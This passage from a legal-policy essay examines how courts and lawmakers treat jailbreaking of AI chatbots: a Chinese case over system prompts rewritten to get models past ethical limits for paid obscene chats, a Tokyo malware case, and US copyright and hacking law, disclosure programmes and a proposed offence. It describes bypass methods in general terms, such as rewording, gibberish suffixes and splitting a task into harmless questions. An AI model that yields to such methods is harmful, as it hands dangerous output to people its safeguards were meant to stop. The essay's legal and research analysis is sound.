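The authorities had trouble choosing a verb. 刘 traces how the accusation against Wang changed:

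| Stage | Offence |
|---|---|
| Police detain Wang | Making obscene material for profit |
| Prosecutors approve the arrest | Making and disseminating it, plus illegal use of an information network |
| Police hand over the case | Making it, plus illegal use of an information network |
| Prosecutors file charges | Disseminating it |
| First judgment, September 2025 | Making it |
| Appeal judgment, December 2026 | Making and disseminating it |

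"Disseminating" is an awkward word for conversations that each had only one reader, and so is "making" when the developers had not written the obscene replies.

### What the system prompts proved

The trial court, in Shanghai's Xuhui district, classed the developers' conduct as "making" obscene material largely because of the system prompts. It found that the developers had written and repeatedly changed these prompts to get past the models' ethical limits, which allowed the app to keep producing obscene text. On this reasoning, the developers made the text because they caused it to exist. *AI software under lens for facilitating porn talk* (Cao, 2026) reports that the court cited evidence that the models would not have produced such text continuously without the changes.

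The court also used the prompts to establish the developers' state of mind. According to Zhang (2026), in *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial*, the court pointed to wording that expressly allowed sexual content, which makes it hard for the developers to claim that the sexual replies surprised them. Other evidence supported the same conclusion. The developers promoted the app by ranking popular characters and rewarding their creators. They reviewed the characters' background descriptions but not the conversations between users and the AI.

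Bypassing the models' safeguards was not an offence in itself, and prosecutors did not need a complaint from the foreign companies whose models Alien Chat used. A developer who sold the same chats from a model without safeguards could have faced the same charge, although prosecutors would have had less evidence of intent.

A case from Jinhua, in Zhejiang province, shows that a conviction does not depend on a jailbreak. 中国新闻周刊's *确认了：系淫秽物品！陈某（00后）等7人获刑* (2026) describes seven people who used AI image tools to make obscene pictures of characters from Chinese cartoons. Over more than a year, they sold over 130,000 pictures for about 160,000 yuan. One of them, a former restaurant worker called Chen, worded his prompts and labels to avoid a platform's moderation. The court convicted all seven and gave them suspended sentences of eight months to two years. It based the convictions and sentences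 on the sales amounts, which investigators had separated from ordinary transfers in the sellers' payment records.

### The defence's objections

Wang's lawyer, Zhou Xiaoyang, disputed the trial court's account of what caused the sexual replies. In South China Morning Post's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026), he says that the foreign models of the time tended to produce such replies anyway, and that technical experts had testified to this. He says Wang had changed the prompt to make the model more intelligent and better at meeting users' emotional needs.

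An experiment could help answer this question. The defence asked for tests of whether the same prompts would necessarily lead to obscene replies. That standard is too strict, because a model can answer the same message differently each time. A fairer test would send a sample of real user messages to the original models many times, with and without the developers' instructions, and compare how often the replies were obscene. A large difference would support the court. Similar rates would cast doubt on the claim that the prompts caused the output, although the prompts would still be evidence of what the developers wanted.

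The appeal court adjourned its first hearing, on 14 January 2026, to consider calling experts on the technical dispute. It held a second hearing on 21 May. The defendants' families and Zhou reported the December judgment. Their accounts included the new offence and the unchanged sentences but not the court's reasons, so it is unclear how the court assessed the technical evidence.

Zhou also argued that the chats were private, that users had steered them towards sex, and that it was hard to say whom they had harmed. The trial court agreed that the conversations lacked the features of dissemination, but still found serious social harm because the amount of material, the number of paying members and the income were all far above the thresholds for a crime. It convicted the developers of making the material, so it did not have to rule that a private chat is a kind of publication.

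The appeal court put "disseminating" back, so it presumably thought that delivering obscene text to thousands of paying customers was enough, even if each saw something different. Two lawyers had made similar arguments to Cao after the trial. Xu Hao said that the chats might look private but the platform was open to the public. Zhu Wei, of the China University of Political Science and Law, said that sexual behaviour in private chats stops being a private matter when a profit-driven platform amplifies it. These are reasonable grounds for regulating the platform, but they are less convincing as a reading of "disseminate" because they would apply to almost any private service with enough customers.

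Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, objected to attributing authorship of the obscene content to the developers. He argued that developers supply a tool and at most help users generate such content, and that it is odd to punish them for helping if the users have committed no crime. The trial court reasoned that China's interim rules on generative AI make service providers responsible, as producers, for what their systems generate, and that these developers had played a decisive part in the content.

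The second half of that answer is stronger than the first. The interim rules are administrative, and having a duty to take responsibility for content is very different from being its criminal author. The rules also came out in July 2023, after the app had launched, though the court found that the developers knew about them and then failed to carry out the required security assessment. But the point about decisive influence does deal with Yan's objection, because if the developers made the material themselves, their guilt does not depend on anyone else's. The users escape liability because they were not trying to make a profit.

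The Legal Daily (法治日报) article *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026) reports a case in which a court in Yuyao, also in Zhejiang, set out this reasoning more fully. A former programmer at a large games company and five others had jailbroken a model, added an image generator and charged users for sexual chats and pictures. The service produced more than 370,000 still images and brought in about 170,000 yuan. The defendants argued that users had picked the characters and typed the instructions. The court replied that users could act only within a framework the defendants had built, and that the defendants had substantial control over the output. It sentenced them to prison terms ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months, and none appealed.

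Control is a sensible test for a service like Alien Chat, which was built to produce obscene material, but it is harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot. Every provider writes system prompts and builds the framework in which its users act. The test therefore also needs to consider what the provider was trying to achieve. Otherwise, it would make OpenAI the author of any output its users manage to extract.

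Finally, Zhou argued that the authorities should have tried a warning or an order to fix the app before turning to criminal law, especially with a start-up working in a new field. The Yuyao judge, Zhu Zhanglin, did not go that far, but accepted that sentencing should consider how AI works. She said that courts should distinguish mass production from generation on request, and public distribution from closed conversations. She also said they should give less weight to the enormous quantities that a model can produce with little effort.

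### The Tokyo malware case

In October 2024, the Tokyo District Court sentenced a 25-year-old man from Kawasaki to three years in prison, suspended for four years, for using generative AI to write malware. Japanese press reports from the time said he had no background in computing. He assembled a program resembling ransomware from the answers of several chatbots, without telling them its purpose. Police did not find that it had damaged anyone's computer.

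Japan's Penal Code makes it a crime to create, without a legitimate reason, a program that gives harmful commands to a computer, if the creator means it to run on other people's machines. Getting round the chatbots' safeguards was not part of the offence, so the man would have been just as guilty if he had written every line himself or if the chatbots had had no safeguards. Hiding his purpose from them may have helped to show that he knew it was bad, but the program itself would have helped to show that too.

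### Intent and assistance in ordinary criminal law

American law treats users in much the same way. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers, explains that AI leaves the analysis of a user's guilt "essentially unchanged". Help from a model excuses the user no more than help from a human accomplice would.

People who supply the tools are harder to convict. To be guilty of aiding a crime, they must do something to further it and want it to succeed. Knowing that some customers are criminals is usually not enough. Just Security illustrates this with two prosecutions. Staff at Backpage, a website full of prostitution adverts, rewrote the adverts to disguise them and coached advertisers on getting past its moderators. Two of its officers pleaded guilty and a jury convicted three more. FedEx kept shipping drugs for online pharmacies after officials warned it about them, but gave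 those pharmacies the same service as everyone else. The government dropped its case four days into the trial.

According to the guide, deliberately configuring a model to bypass its safety filters could show a provider's intent to assist. By that standard, the Alien Chat prompts would be strong evidence in an American court too. But aiding is a crime only if there is an underlying crime, so Yan's objection about the innocent users would be stronger there, unless prosecutors could show, as in Shanghai, that the developers had committed the offence themselves.

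The same distinction applies to people who share jailbreaks. A hobbyist who posts a general jailbreak on a forum is closer to FedEx, because researchers and curious users will try it as well as criminals. Somebody who adapts a jailbreak for a customer, knowing the customer plans to extort a hospital, is much closer to Backpage. In a speech in August 2025, the acting head of the Justice Department's criminal division said that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". He was talking about digital assets, but described the law as neutral between technologies.

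### A dangerous answer that nobody has used

Suppose a man working alone jailbreaks a chatbot, gets accurate directions for making a biological weapon, saves them and does nothing else.

He has not harmed anyone. Under US federal law, an attempt requires an intention to commit the crime and a "substantial step" towards it, and looking up how to do something usually counts only as preparation. Conspiracy can apply before any harm occurs, but it requires an agreement with another person, and a chatbot is not a person. Nobody has helped him commit a crime, because he has not yet committed one. If he went on to order equipment and cultures, prosecutors could argue that he had taken a substantial step, and the saved conversation would be important evidence against him.

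The jailbreak would be less useful as evidence against the man who sought weapon directions than it was against the developers in Shanghai. Working hard to get past a refusal shows that someone really wanted the answer. That was nearly all the prosecution needed in the Alien Chat case, because the crime was selling obscene output for profit. In the weapons case, the prosecution has to prove what the man meant to do with the directions, and his effort to get them does not show that.

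The gap is narrower for some kinds of output and in some countries. In the Tokyo case, the man committed the crime by creating the program for harmful use, before he had attacked anyone. Britain's Computer Misuse Act makes it an offence to obtain a program or data with the intention of using it for hacking. Under its Terrorism Act 2000, it is an offence to collect information likely to be useful to a terrorist without a reasonable excuse. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the person was planning an attack, so the saved directions might be enough for a conviction.

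Where no such law applies, the police can investigate the man and the provider can close his account. But a prosecutor would probably have to wait for him to do something more, unless lawmakers made it an offence to obtain the answer.

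## The refused copyright exemption: how bans affect safety researchers

A law against obtaining forbidden answers could also apply to people who obtain them to get a safeguard fixed. US researchers were worried about one existing law, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, and asked for an exemption. The government refused in October 2024, largely because it doubted that the law applied to jailbreak prompts.

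### How the exemptions work

Congress passed section 1201 in 1998, when it feared that people would use digital technology to make and share near-perfect copies of films and music. The law's ban on bypassing technical locks can apply to someone who never makes an illegal copy, so Congress added some permanent exceptions and a procedure for creating temporary ones.

Every three years, anyone can petition for a new exemption. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, collects evidence, consults a Commerce Department agency called the NTIA, and makes a recommendation to the Librarian of Congress, who decides. Petitioners must show that the ban prevents lawful uses of a type of work or is likely to within the next three years. The first round, in 2000, produced two exemptions. In 2024 the Register recommended more than two dozen, including ones for jailbreaking phones, repairing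 tractors and doing good-faith security research.

An exemption lifts only the ban on bypassing access controls. The U.S. Copyright Office repeated in a June 2026 notice that the exemption process cannot exempt anyone from the separate ban on supplying tools for bypassing them.

### The petition for AI research

In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption that would let researchers study bias in generative AI models. His supporters widened the request to "trustworthiness" research, which also covered harmful answers. These supporters included a group of academics, the bug-reporting company HackerOne and the Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection for security research. They argued that the existing exemption for security research might not cover testing whether a model can be made to discriminate by race. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator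 Mark Warner wrote letters stressing the value of the research.

The organisations that license the encryption on DVDs and Blu-ray discs were among those who opposed the exemption. Manufacturers were adding AI to televisions and disc players, and the organisations feared that it would let people break the copy protection on those devices. A coalition of copyright owners objected that the petitioners had not identified any lock that researchers needed to bypass. The App Association, a lobbying group for software companies, wanted researchers to get permission before testing systems. 404 Media's *It May Soon Be Legal to Jailbreak AI* quotes the association's president, Morgan Reed, as saying that someone who tests a system without telling the company is "essentially a potentially malicious hacker".

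The Register, Shira Perlmutter, explained her decision in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024). She limited her analysis to AI services that run on a provider's own computers, because nearly all the petitioners' evidence concerned them. She thought the research was valuable and probably did not infringe copyright, but she found that section 1201 was not preventing it. A provider that dislikes a researcher's work can close the researcher's account, and an exemption would not stop that.

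The petitioners' own examples supported Perlmutter. Midjourney, which runs an image generator, had banned an artist who was documenting how the generator reproduced copyrighted characters. He opened two more accounts and finished the project, and there was no sign that Midjourney had threatened him under section 1201. Baidu had suspended researchers' accounts after repeated jailbreak attempts on its chatbot, so they ran a smaller experiment. They did not say that fear of the law had stopped them from getting around the suspensions. Perlmutter also listed studies that had gone ahead without apparent trouble, including *Do Anything Now*, the survey of shared jailbreak prompts by Shen and colleagues.

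Published studies are weak evidence that the law deters nobody, because abandoned projects rarely lead to papers. But the petitioners did not describe any such project in the several months they had to do so.

### Is a refusal a copyright lock?

Perlmutter also considered whether jailbreaking a chatbot violates section 1201 at all. Under the statute, a lock counts only if people normally have to supply information, such as a password, or carry out a process, with the copyright owner's authority, to get access to the work. Bypassing a lock means avoiding, removing, deactivating or impairing it without the copyright owner's permission.

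She concluded that a model's safeguards are not locks in this sense. They do not require a key, and "a near infinite variety of prompts" will pass the filters and get an answer. It was also unclear which copyrighted work the safeguards protected. Nobody had settled whether a model can be copyrighted, or whether people who use one through a website gain access to it.

Even if the safeguards were locks, she doubted that a jailbreak prompt bypasses them. Such prompts may "avoid the intent of the algorithmic safeguards", but she found no evidence that they are "processed differently than other prompts". The filter processes the jailbreak as usual but fails to block it. Any penalty then comes from "the platform's interpretation of its terms of service". She thought that strings of seemingly random text, which an automated search can find, came closest to traditional circumvention, but doubted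 that even these would qualify.

Perlmutter dealt with three related practices in much the same way:

- A login system is a real lock, but a person who signs in with valid credentials has not bypassed it, even if the provider has forbidden them to use the service. Most of the district courts that have considered this agree.
- A limit on how many prompts a user can send is not a lock, because it requires the user to wait, not to supply anything.
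- A model's safety training is unlikely to be a lock that someone breaks by retraining the model, partly because harmless retraining can weaken refusals by accident.

The point about credentials also matters outside research. In its lawsuit against Storm-2139, Microsoft argues that using stolen access keys amounts to bypassing a lock on its software. Perlmutter's reasoning would weaken that claim, because the keys were valid and the system accepted them. It would also weaken Microsoft's other argument, that the group got round its content filters.

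The NTIA agreed with almost all of this but supported the exemption, because it thought one kind of jailbreak did break the law. Many chatbots are trained not to reveal their system prompts, and the NTIA argued that someone who uses a jailbreak to extract a system prompt has bypassed a technical measure. The argument is stronger here than for most jailbreaks, because a system prompt is an existing text that might well be under copyright, and the chatbot's refusal keeps the user from reading it. Perlmutter replied only that jailbreak prompting, as the petitioners had described it, was unlikely to qualify as bypassing a technical measure, but a court might side with the NTIA.

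### A refusal that helped researchers

The petitioners lost the exemption but got an official opinion that they probably did not need it. *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, calls the reasoning "actually good news" and says the Office made clear that jailbreak prompts alone do not violate section 1201. That slightly overstates the opinion, because Perlmutter wrote "unlikely" and limited her conclusions to the evidence she had received. Courts also do not have to follow her.

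She also argued that granting the exemption might have harmed researchers by implying that anyone outside its terms was breaking the law. This worry is sensible, because an exemption for "good-faith trustworthiness research" would have encouraged companies to argue that journalists, hobbyists and commercial rivals needed an exemption too.

An official at the Copyright Office told IPWatchdog that the refusal was not a judgment on the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201" (*Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024). Perlmutter suggested that Congress might want to act, and invited the researchers to return with better evidence. But she said she would have "significant reservations" about an exemption for testing on servers that researchers had no right to use. Running a large model is expensive, and heavy unauthorised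 testing could make it harder for companies to offer cheap or free services.

Petitions for the next round of exemptions were due in August 2026, and the U.S. Copyright Office has sorted the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). It is unclear from the summary whether anyone has again requested an exemption for AI research, because the subjects of the classes are not listed. Supporters must submit their evidence by 7 December 2026, and opponents by 22 February 2027.

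The Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which faces opposition. The security research exemption is listed in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions*, so it should continue until October 2030. In 2024 the NTIA asked Perlmutter to read that exemption as covering some AI research, arguing that a biased or harmful answer is itself a security flaw, but she declined. The exemption also requires the researcher to have acquired the device lawfully or to have its operator's permission, which would exclude most of the testing at issue.

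### DeCSS and the ban on tools

If a prompt does not bypass a lock, a website that publishes prompts is not supplying a tool for bypassing one. A legislature could change that, and the history of a program called DeCSS suggests what would follow.

DVDs are encrypted with a system called CSS. The DVD Copy Control Association, which opposed the AI exemption, licenses it to makers of players. In 1999 a Norwegian teenager, Jon Johansen, and two people he knew online released DeCSS, a small program that removed the encryption. The hacker magazine *2600* posted the code on its website, and eight film studios sued.

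In January 2000 a federal judge in New York, Lewis Kaplan, ordered the magazine to take the code down. It complied, but published links to copies on other sites. After a trial that summer, Kaplan banned the links as well, and rejected the argument that an order was pointless because the code was already widely available. The appeal court upheld his order in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). It accepted that computer code is speech, but held that Congress could restrict DeCSS because of what the program does, regardless of any idea it expresses.

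The orders had little effect on who could get the code. Supporters copied it to hundreds of websites, printed it on T-shirts and turned it into a poem. The association also sued in California under trade secret law, but an appeal court lifted an order against one man who had republished the code, because by then it had spread too widely to be much of a secret. Norwegian courts acquitted Johansen twice. The ban was far more effective against businesses. 321 Studios, an American company that sold DVD-copying software, lost in court in 2004 and closed within months.

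The 1998 Act also affected researchers. In 2000 a music industry group invited the public to try to remove its digital watermarks. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his colleagues succeeded, but gave up the chance of prize money because it came with a confidentiality agreement. The industry then warned them that publishing their results could expose them to action under the Act, and they withdrew their paper from a conference. The warning delayed their presentation by four months, until after they had gone to court and the industry had said it would not sue.

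A jailbreak prompt is easier to copy than DeCSS, since it is ordinary text. DeCSS kept working because the studios could not change the encryption on discs that people already owned, but the provider of a closed model can usually block a jailbreak once it knows about it. Keeping the prompt secret for a few weeks may therefore do more good than a permanent ban on publishing it, which would also stop other researchers from learning what went wrong. Open-weight models are more like the DVDs, because nobody can fix the copies people already have.

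### Testing without permission

Section 1201 was never the main danger for people who test models without permission. They run more risk under their contract with the provider.

OpenAI's terms in 2024 forbade users to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations", which describes most red-teaming. An exemption from section 1201 cannot change a contract, as a lawyer for the copyright owners pointed out at the Copyright Office's hearing, although 404 Media reported that the proposed exemption would protect researchers who broke such terms. Providers rarely sue anyone over their terms, so lawsuits against researchers are unlikely. Account suspensions are common, according to Shayne Longpre, an MIT researcher who backed the exemption. A suspension can be a serious loss to an academic who needs the same account for other work.

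The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) has posed less risk to researchers since *Van Buren*, as long as they use their own accounts and stay out of restricted areas. The risk grows if the provider bans them and they return under another name. Perlmutter thought that opening a new account after a ban does not violate section 1201, but added in a footnote that she was not approving of it. A researcher who took her opinion as permission could end up with a worse problem under the CFAA.

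Fraud law can apply if a researcher lies to get access to a model. The federal wire fraud statute punishes the use of electronic communications in a scheme to obtain money or property by deception. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that someone who wins a contract through an important lie can be guilty even without intending to cause a loss. So a researcher who opens an account under a false name cannot use having paid full price as a defense. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the lie mattered to the provider and that access to a model counts as property.

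The Justice Department's May 2022 policy tells federal prosecutors to decline CFAA charges for good-faith security research. The policy defines this as testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to make that kind of system or its users safer. Someone who looks for flaws in order to extort a system's owners is not acting in good faith, even if they claim to be doing research.

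The policy covers only charges under the CFAA, and the department can change it. It does not bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing. Because the policy refers to security flaws, it also raises the question Perlmutter declined to answer, whether a chatbot that gives racist advice has one. Getting a model to help with malware fits the definition more easily. The department's letter supporting AI research suggests that it would read the policy generously, but the letter gives defendants no rights.

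### Who accepts a jailbreak report

Researchers who accept these risks may have nobody to tell about what they find. In August 2026, Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety training programme MATS, and Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, said that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a specific way to report jailbreaks.

| Developer | Route | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Bug bounty, a programme that pays for reports, open to accepted applicants | Confidentiality agreement, which covers even jailbreaks that Anthropic has fixed |
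| Anthropic, for hacking with Fable 5 | Unpaid programme, open to anyone | No confidentiality agreement; researchers can tell other affected companies, and can publish once they have coordinated the timing |
| OpenAI, for the same weapons categories | Bug bounty for accepted applicants | Confidentiality agreement covering all prompts, answers, findings and communications |
| Google DeepMind | Feedback button and legal complaint form | No promise of action |
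| xAI | Email address | Outside the bug bounty |
| Meta | None specified | Jailbreaks excluded from its programme for reporting security flaws |

Barton-Cooper emailed xAI in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak. He attached screenshots of several answers, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He says he received only an automated reply. This is one person's account of one report, and xAI may have acted on it without telling him, but a researcher who hears nothing further cannot know whether it is safe to publish.

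Under the confidentiality agreements, a researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may not be free to warn the others. Anthropic's weapons programme forbids participants to disclose "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" without its express consent. The agreements also appear to contain no exception for telling a government. Anyone who refuses to sign or is not accepted into the programme can try personal contacts at the company or post the jailbreak on social media, where attackers can read it too.

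Anthropic's more open programme for hacking shows that a company can manage without such an agreement. Gleave and Barton-Cooper attribute the difference to outside pressure, because Anthropic set up the programme after the government had forced Fable 5 offline. Another possible explanation is that a leak about biological weapons could do more lasting harm, since nobody can patch the human body against a new pathogen the way a defender can often patch software against hacking. That would justify keeping the dangerous answers secret, but not concealing that a jailbreak existed.

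### Reasons for secrecy

The companies' best argument for secrecy is that publishing a jailbreak before it is fixed helps attackers. The argument still holds to some extent after the fix, because many of the prompts that OpenAI blocked in 2023 worked again when reworded, and a jailbreak that one company has fixed may still work on another's model.

Google gives a different reason for not running a reporting programme. It says fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", which does not suit a system built around quick repairs. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. Anthropic's three-week fix for the "fix this code" technique supports them, although it also increased false positives. Even if a fix takes years, the company still needs to know what to work on.

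The companies also have reasons they are less likely to give. A successful universal jailbreak is embarrassing to a company that advertises how well its models resist attack. A written report could also help someone who later sues over harm the model caused, by proving that the company knew about the weakness. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that fear of such lawsuits could discourage developers from documenting risks. There is no direct evidence that this fear explains any company's silence, but companies clearly care about liability. In April 2026 OpenAI testified for a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, then withdrew its support after public criticism.

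Secrecy has drawbacks for the companies too. When OpenAI announced a bounty for biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, many commenters on the forum Hacker News objected to the confidentiality agreement, and one who worked in the area called it "a lot to ask". Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market.

### A clearinghouse

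Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to narrow their agreements now. Researchers would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret, but could describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. They could tell governments and other affected companies at any time. This would deal with most of the danger from reworded prompts, since a general description gives an attacker much less to copy.

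In the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would accept reports all year. It would check submitters' identities, rate each jailbreak against a common standard (Anthropic's draft severity scale could be a starting point), and notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at once. The companies would have a limited time to fix the problem. The researcher could then publish and collect a reward jointly funded by the companies. The clearinghouse would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the fixes took.

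This approach is modelled on CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process. The tool is at an early stage, and companies can ignore it.

An AI clearinghouse would have a harder job than CERT/CC in some ways. A software flaw usually affects one product and has a definite fix, while a jailbreak may work on a dozen models to different degrees and, after being blocked, work again once reworded. The clearinghouse would also hold working jailbreaks for the most dangerous subjects, which would make it an attractive target for spies and criminals. It could reduce that risk by deleting the harmful answers once specialists had rated them.

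### Safe harbours

A reporting channel does not protect the researchers who use it from legal action. For that they need a safe harbour, which is a promise or rule that shields good-faith testing. It is hard to write one that attackers cannot use as an excuse.

The easiest protection for a provider to offer researchers is a promise not to sue. Longpre and colleagues point out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that this would "not prevent account suspensions", so they want providers to promise not to suspend good-faith researchers either. But suspension is one of a provider's main defences against attackers, who may send the same prompts as researchers. Separate registered accounts for researchers would help, because the provider could still suspend other accounts and an attacker would have to give a verified identity to get the protection.

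The App Association prefers a rule that requires researchers to get permission in advance. This would exclude more attackers, but it would also let a company turn away its critics. An outside body could grant the permission instead. For some tests, official permission may be the only workable option. A researcher who tests whether a model will produce sexual images of children could commit a serious crime if it does, and no promise from the provider can make that legal. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorised developers and child-protection organisations carry out such tests.

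The Justice Department's policy depends on whether a researcher acted in good faith. It protects independent researchers without requiring them to ask permission, but they can't be sure it covers them until a prosecutor has judged their motives. An attacker who is arrested can also claim to have acted in good faith.

Latvia is considering a rule based more on conduct. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security research, the country's defence ministry published a draft in July that would let people probe important computer systems for flaws. They could access data "only to the extent necessary for vulnerability discovery". A court can judge whether someone copied more data than they needed much more easily than it can judge their intent.

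A similar rule for jailbreaks could protect researchers who stop once they have shown that a safeguard fails, keep dangerous answers private and report the method promptly. The duty to report would best distinguish researchers from attackers, because someone who wants to keep using a jailbreak has little reason to help get it blocked. An attacker could still use a jailbreak before reporting it, so the protection should cover only the testing, not any use of the answers.

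This design works only if somebody reliable receives the reports and records when they arrive. Without such a clearinghouse, a researcher in Barton-Cooper's position would have to use an automated reply as proof of compliance.

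## A direct ban on jailbreaking: defining the offence and detecting it

No country is known to have made jailbreaking a language model a crime in itself. No bill to do so is known either, although one could easily have gone unnoticed in a small or local legislature. Lawmakers have focused on illegal output and on the companies that run the models.

### The nearest laws and one advocate

A South Korean bill would target a model's output directly. The Korea Times' *Korea moves to criminalize AI-generated sexual content of fictional people* (2026) reports that ten lawmakers want to punish anyone who makes, distributes, possesses or views such content, even if it depicts no real victim. They proposed the bill after a court in Goyang acquitted a man over AI-generated nude images. The bill would apply regardless of how the person got a model to produce the content.

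European law has no jailbreaking offence either. Fiorinelli and Zucca (2025) write in *Regulating AI to Combat Tech-Crimes* that neither the EU's cybercrime legislation nor its AI Act directly addresses the criminal misuse of generative AI. They think that, depending on the country, jailbreaking could still fall under laws on unauthorised access, on using technology for fraud or other harm, or on distributing harmful material.

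Kilovaty (2024), a law professor at the University of Arkansas, makes the clearest call for prosecuting people who jailbreak models. He argues in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* that the main US hacking law, the CFAA, already covers some of them. He compares a jailbreak to SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into an ordinary web form to read or change restricted records. Both make software do something its code normally prevents. He thinks it makes little difference that a model generates its answer instead of retrieving it from storage.

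Kilovaty would prosecute only a "limited subset" of cases, mainly severe ones such as obtaining malicious code. But his example of a deliberate bypass is much milder. Researchers added a string of odd characters to a request, and the model wrote a social media post encouraging drunk driving. Such posts are generally legal in the United States, and anyone could write one without AI. The odd characters are good evidence that the user meant to get past the safeguard, but they don't show whether the answer was dangerous.

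Kilovaty concedes that the law may need a new approach, based more on the user's state of mind and the nature of the content. He also points out that the CFAA treats obtaining information as more serious if it is worth over $5,000, which is a poor measure of malware's danger. With those two changes, his proposal would be close to a new offence.

### What a ban could achieve

Suppose a legislature made it a crime to bypass a model's safeguards intentionally in order to obtain prohibited output.

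The police could then act before anyone was hurt. The man who saves a chatbot's directions for a biological weapon and does nothing else would be guilty as soon as he received them. Waiting for him to order equipment, as US prosecutors probably have to now, is risky when the possible harm is so large and irreversible.

A ban might also deter casual users. Most people who shared jailbreak prompts in 2023 did so only once, and someone who is just curious has little to gain from breaking the law. Providers could show a legal warning whenever a model refused a request.

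The best argument for a ban, though, is that it would make it easier to prosecute people who sell jailbreaks. Trend Micro's *KI-Cybercrime* describes "jailbreaking-as-a-service" and says criminals seem to have given up training their own models in favour of jailbreaking existing ones. Someone who sells a general-purpose jailbreak can claim not to know what customers do with it. If bypassing safeguards were itself illegal, nearly every customer would be committing a crime, and the seller would know it. Sellers are also easier to find than their customers.

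A ban would add much less against people who use the answer to commit a crime. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) calls their legal position straightforward, because a user who commits a criminal act with the necessary intent is already liable.

### Four people who reword a request

Four people each ask a chatbot for help, get a refusal and reword the request until the model answers. The first is a novelist who wants the poisoning in her thriller to be convincing. The second is a security worker who has a client's written permission to test its network and needs attack code to do it. The third is a teenager who wants to see if a jailbreak from a forum works, and asks for ransomware because it is the worst thing he can think of. The fourth plans to poison a relative.

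All four intentionally bypassed a safeguard to get something the provider meant to block, so all four are guilty. But the poisoner might have avoided the offence by splitting his task into questions that looked like chemistry homework. If the model had answered them all without refusing, he would not have bypassed any safeguard.

"Bypass" is hard to define. People often reword a refused request because they think the model misunderstood it. A programmer who types "fix this code" may be getting round a block, as Amazon's researchers did, or may just have broken code. The law could require the user to believe that a particular wording would defeat a safeguard. But the novelist might believe that when she truthfully explains that she is writing a novel, and it would be odd to criminalise giving an honest reason.

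If the offence required deception, it would not cover the novelist or the security worker, as long as they told the truth. It would also not cover an attacker who used gibberish found by an automated search, because gibberish makes no false claim.

The law would also have to say whether a jailbreak attempt must succeed to be an offence. The same prompt could get a forbidden answer for one person and not for another, so requiring success would make guilt depend on luck. But if an attempt were enough, someone could be convicted for a single failed rewording.

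### Who decides what is prohibited

The simplest definition of "prohibited output" is whatever the provider's usage policy forbids, but providers forbid different things. *JailbreakRadar* (2024) compared the policies of OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta. All five covered malware. Only OpenAI and Microsoft listed political activities, and every company except Amazon listed adult content. Only OpenAI, Google and Amazon listed bypassing safety filters as a separate violation.

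Under such a law, the same request could be a crime on one service and legal on another. A company could change what counts as a crime by editing a web page, perhaps for commercial reasons. The law also would not protect anyone from the least careful companies' models, because a model without safeguards has none to bypass.

A legislature could write its own list instead. Tseng, Li and colleagues (2026) built *LJ-Bench* from criminal law, mainly California's, because earlier tests of jailbreaks had taken their forbidden subjects from companies' terms of service. Its 630 questions cover 76 types of crime, which gives some idea of how long a legislature's list might be. Earlier tests had barely covered 41 of those types.

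But this is a list of crimes, and asking about a crime is usually legal. Tseng and colleagues assume that everyone who asks one of their questions means harm, though they admit that scholars, lawyers and teachers ask such questions too. That assumption is reasonable when testing a model, because a mistake leads at worst to an unnecessary refusal, but a criminal court has to start by presuming that the person meant no harm.

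A short list would be more workable. It might cover usable directions for weapons of mass destruction, working malware and sexual images of children. Prosecutors would then need an expert to confirm that the directions or code would work, because otherwise someone could go to prison for obtaining plausible directions or code that didn't work. The court would also have to handle the dangerous material with care.

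### Intent to bypass or intent to harm

The table shows who would be guilty under three versions of the offence. Each version keeps the conditions of the one to its left.

| Person | Intent to bypass is enough | Output must also be on a short statutory list | User must also intend harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelist | Guilty | Guilty only if she gets usable directions for a listed weapon | Not guilty |
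| Security worker | Guilty | Guilty, unless the law exempts authorised work | Not guilty |
| Teenager | Guilty | Guilty if the ransomware works | Not guilty |
| Poisoner who rewords a refused request | Guilty | Probably not guilty, since an ordinary poison would not be listed | Not guilty unless the list is longer |
| Poisoner who asks only innocent-looking questions | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |

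With the short list, the offence covers a bored teenager but not a man planning a murder. Adding ordinary poisons to the list would cover the man, but it would also cover the novelist again unless prosecutors had to prove intent to harm.

Requiring intent to harm protects the three harmless users. But it also brings back the difficulty the ban was supposed to avoid, because prosecutors would have to prove what someone planned to do with an answer he had not yet used.

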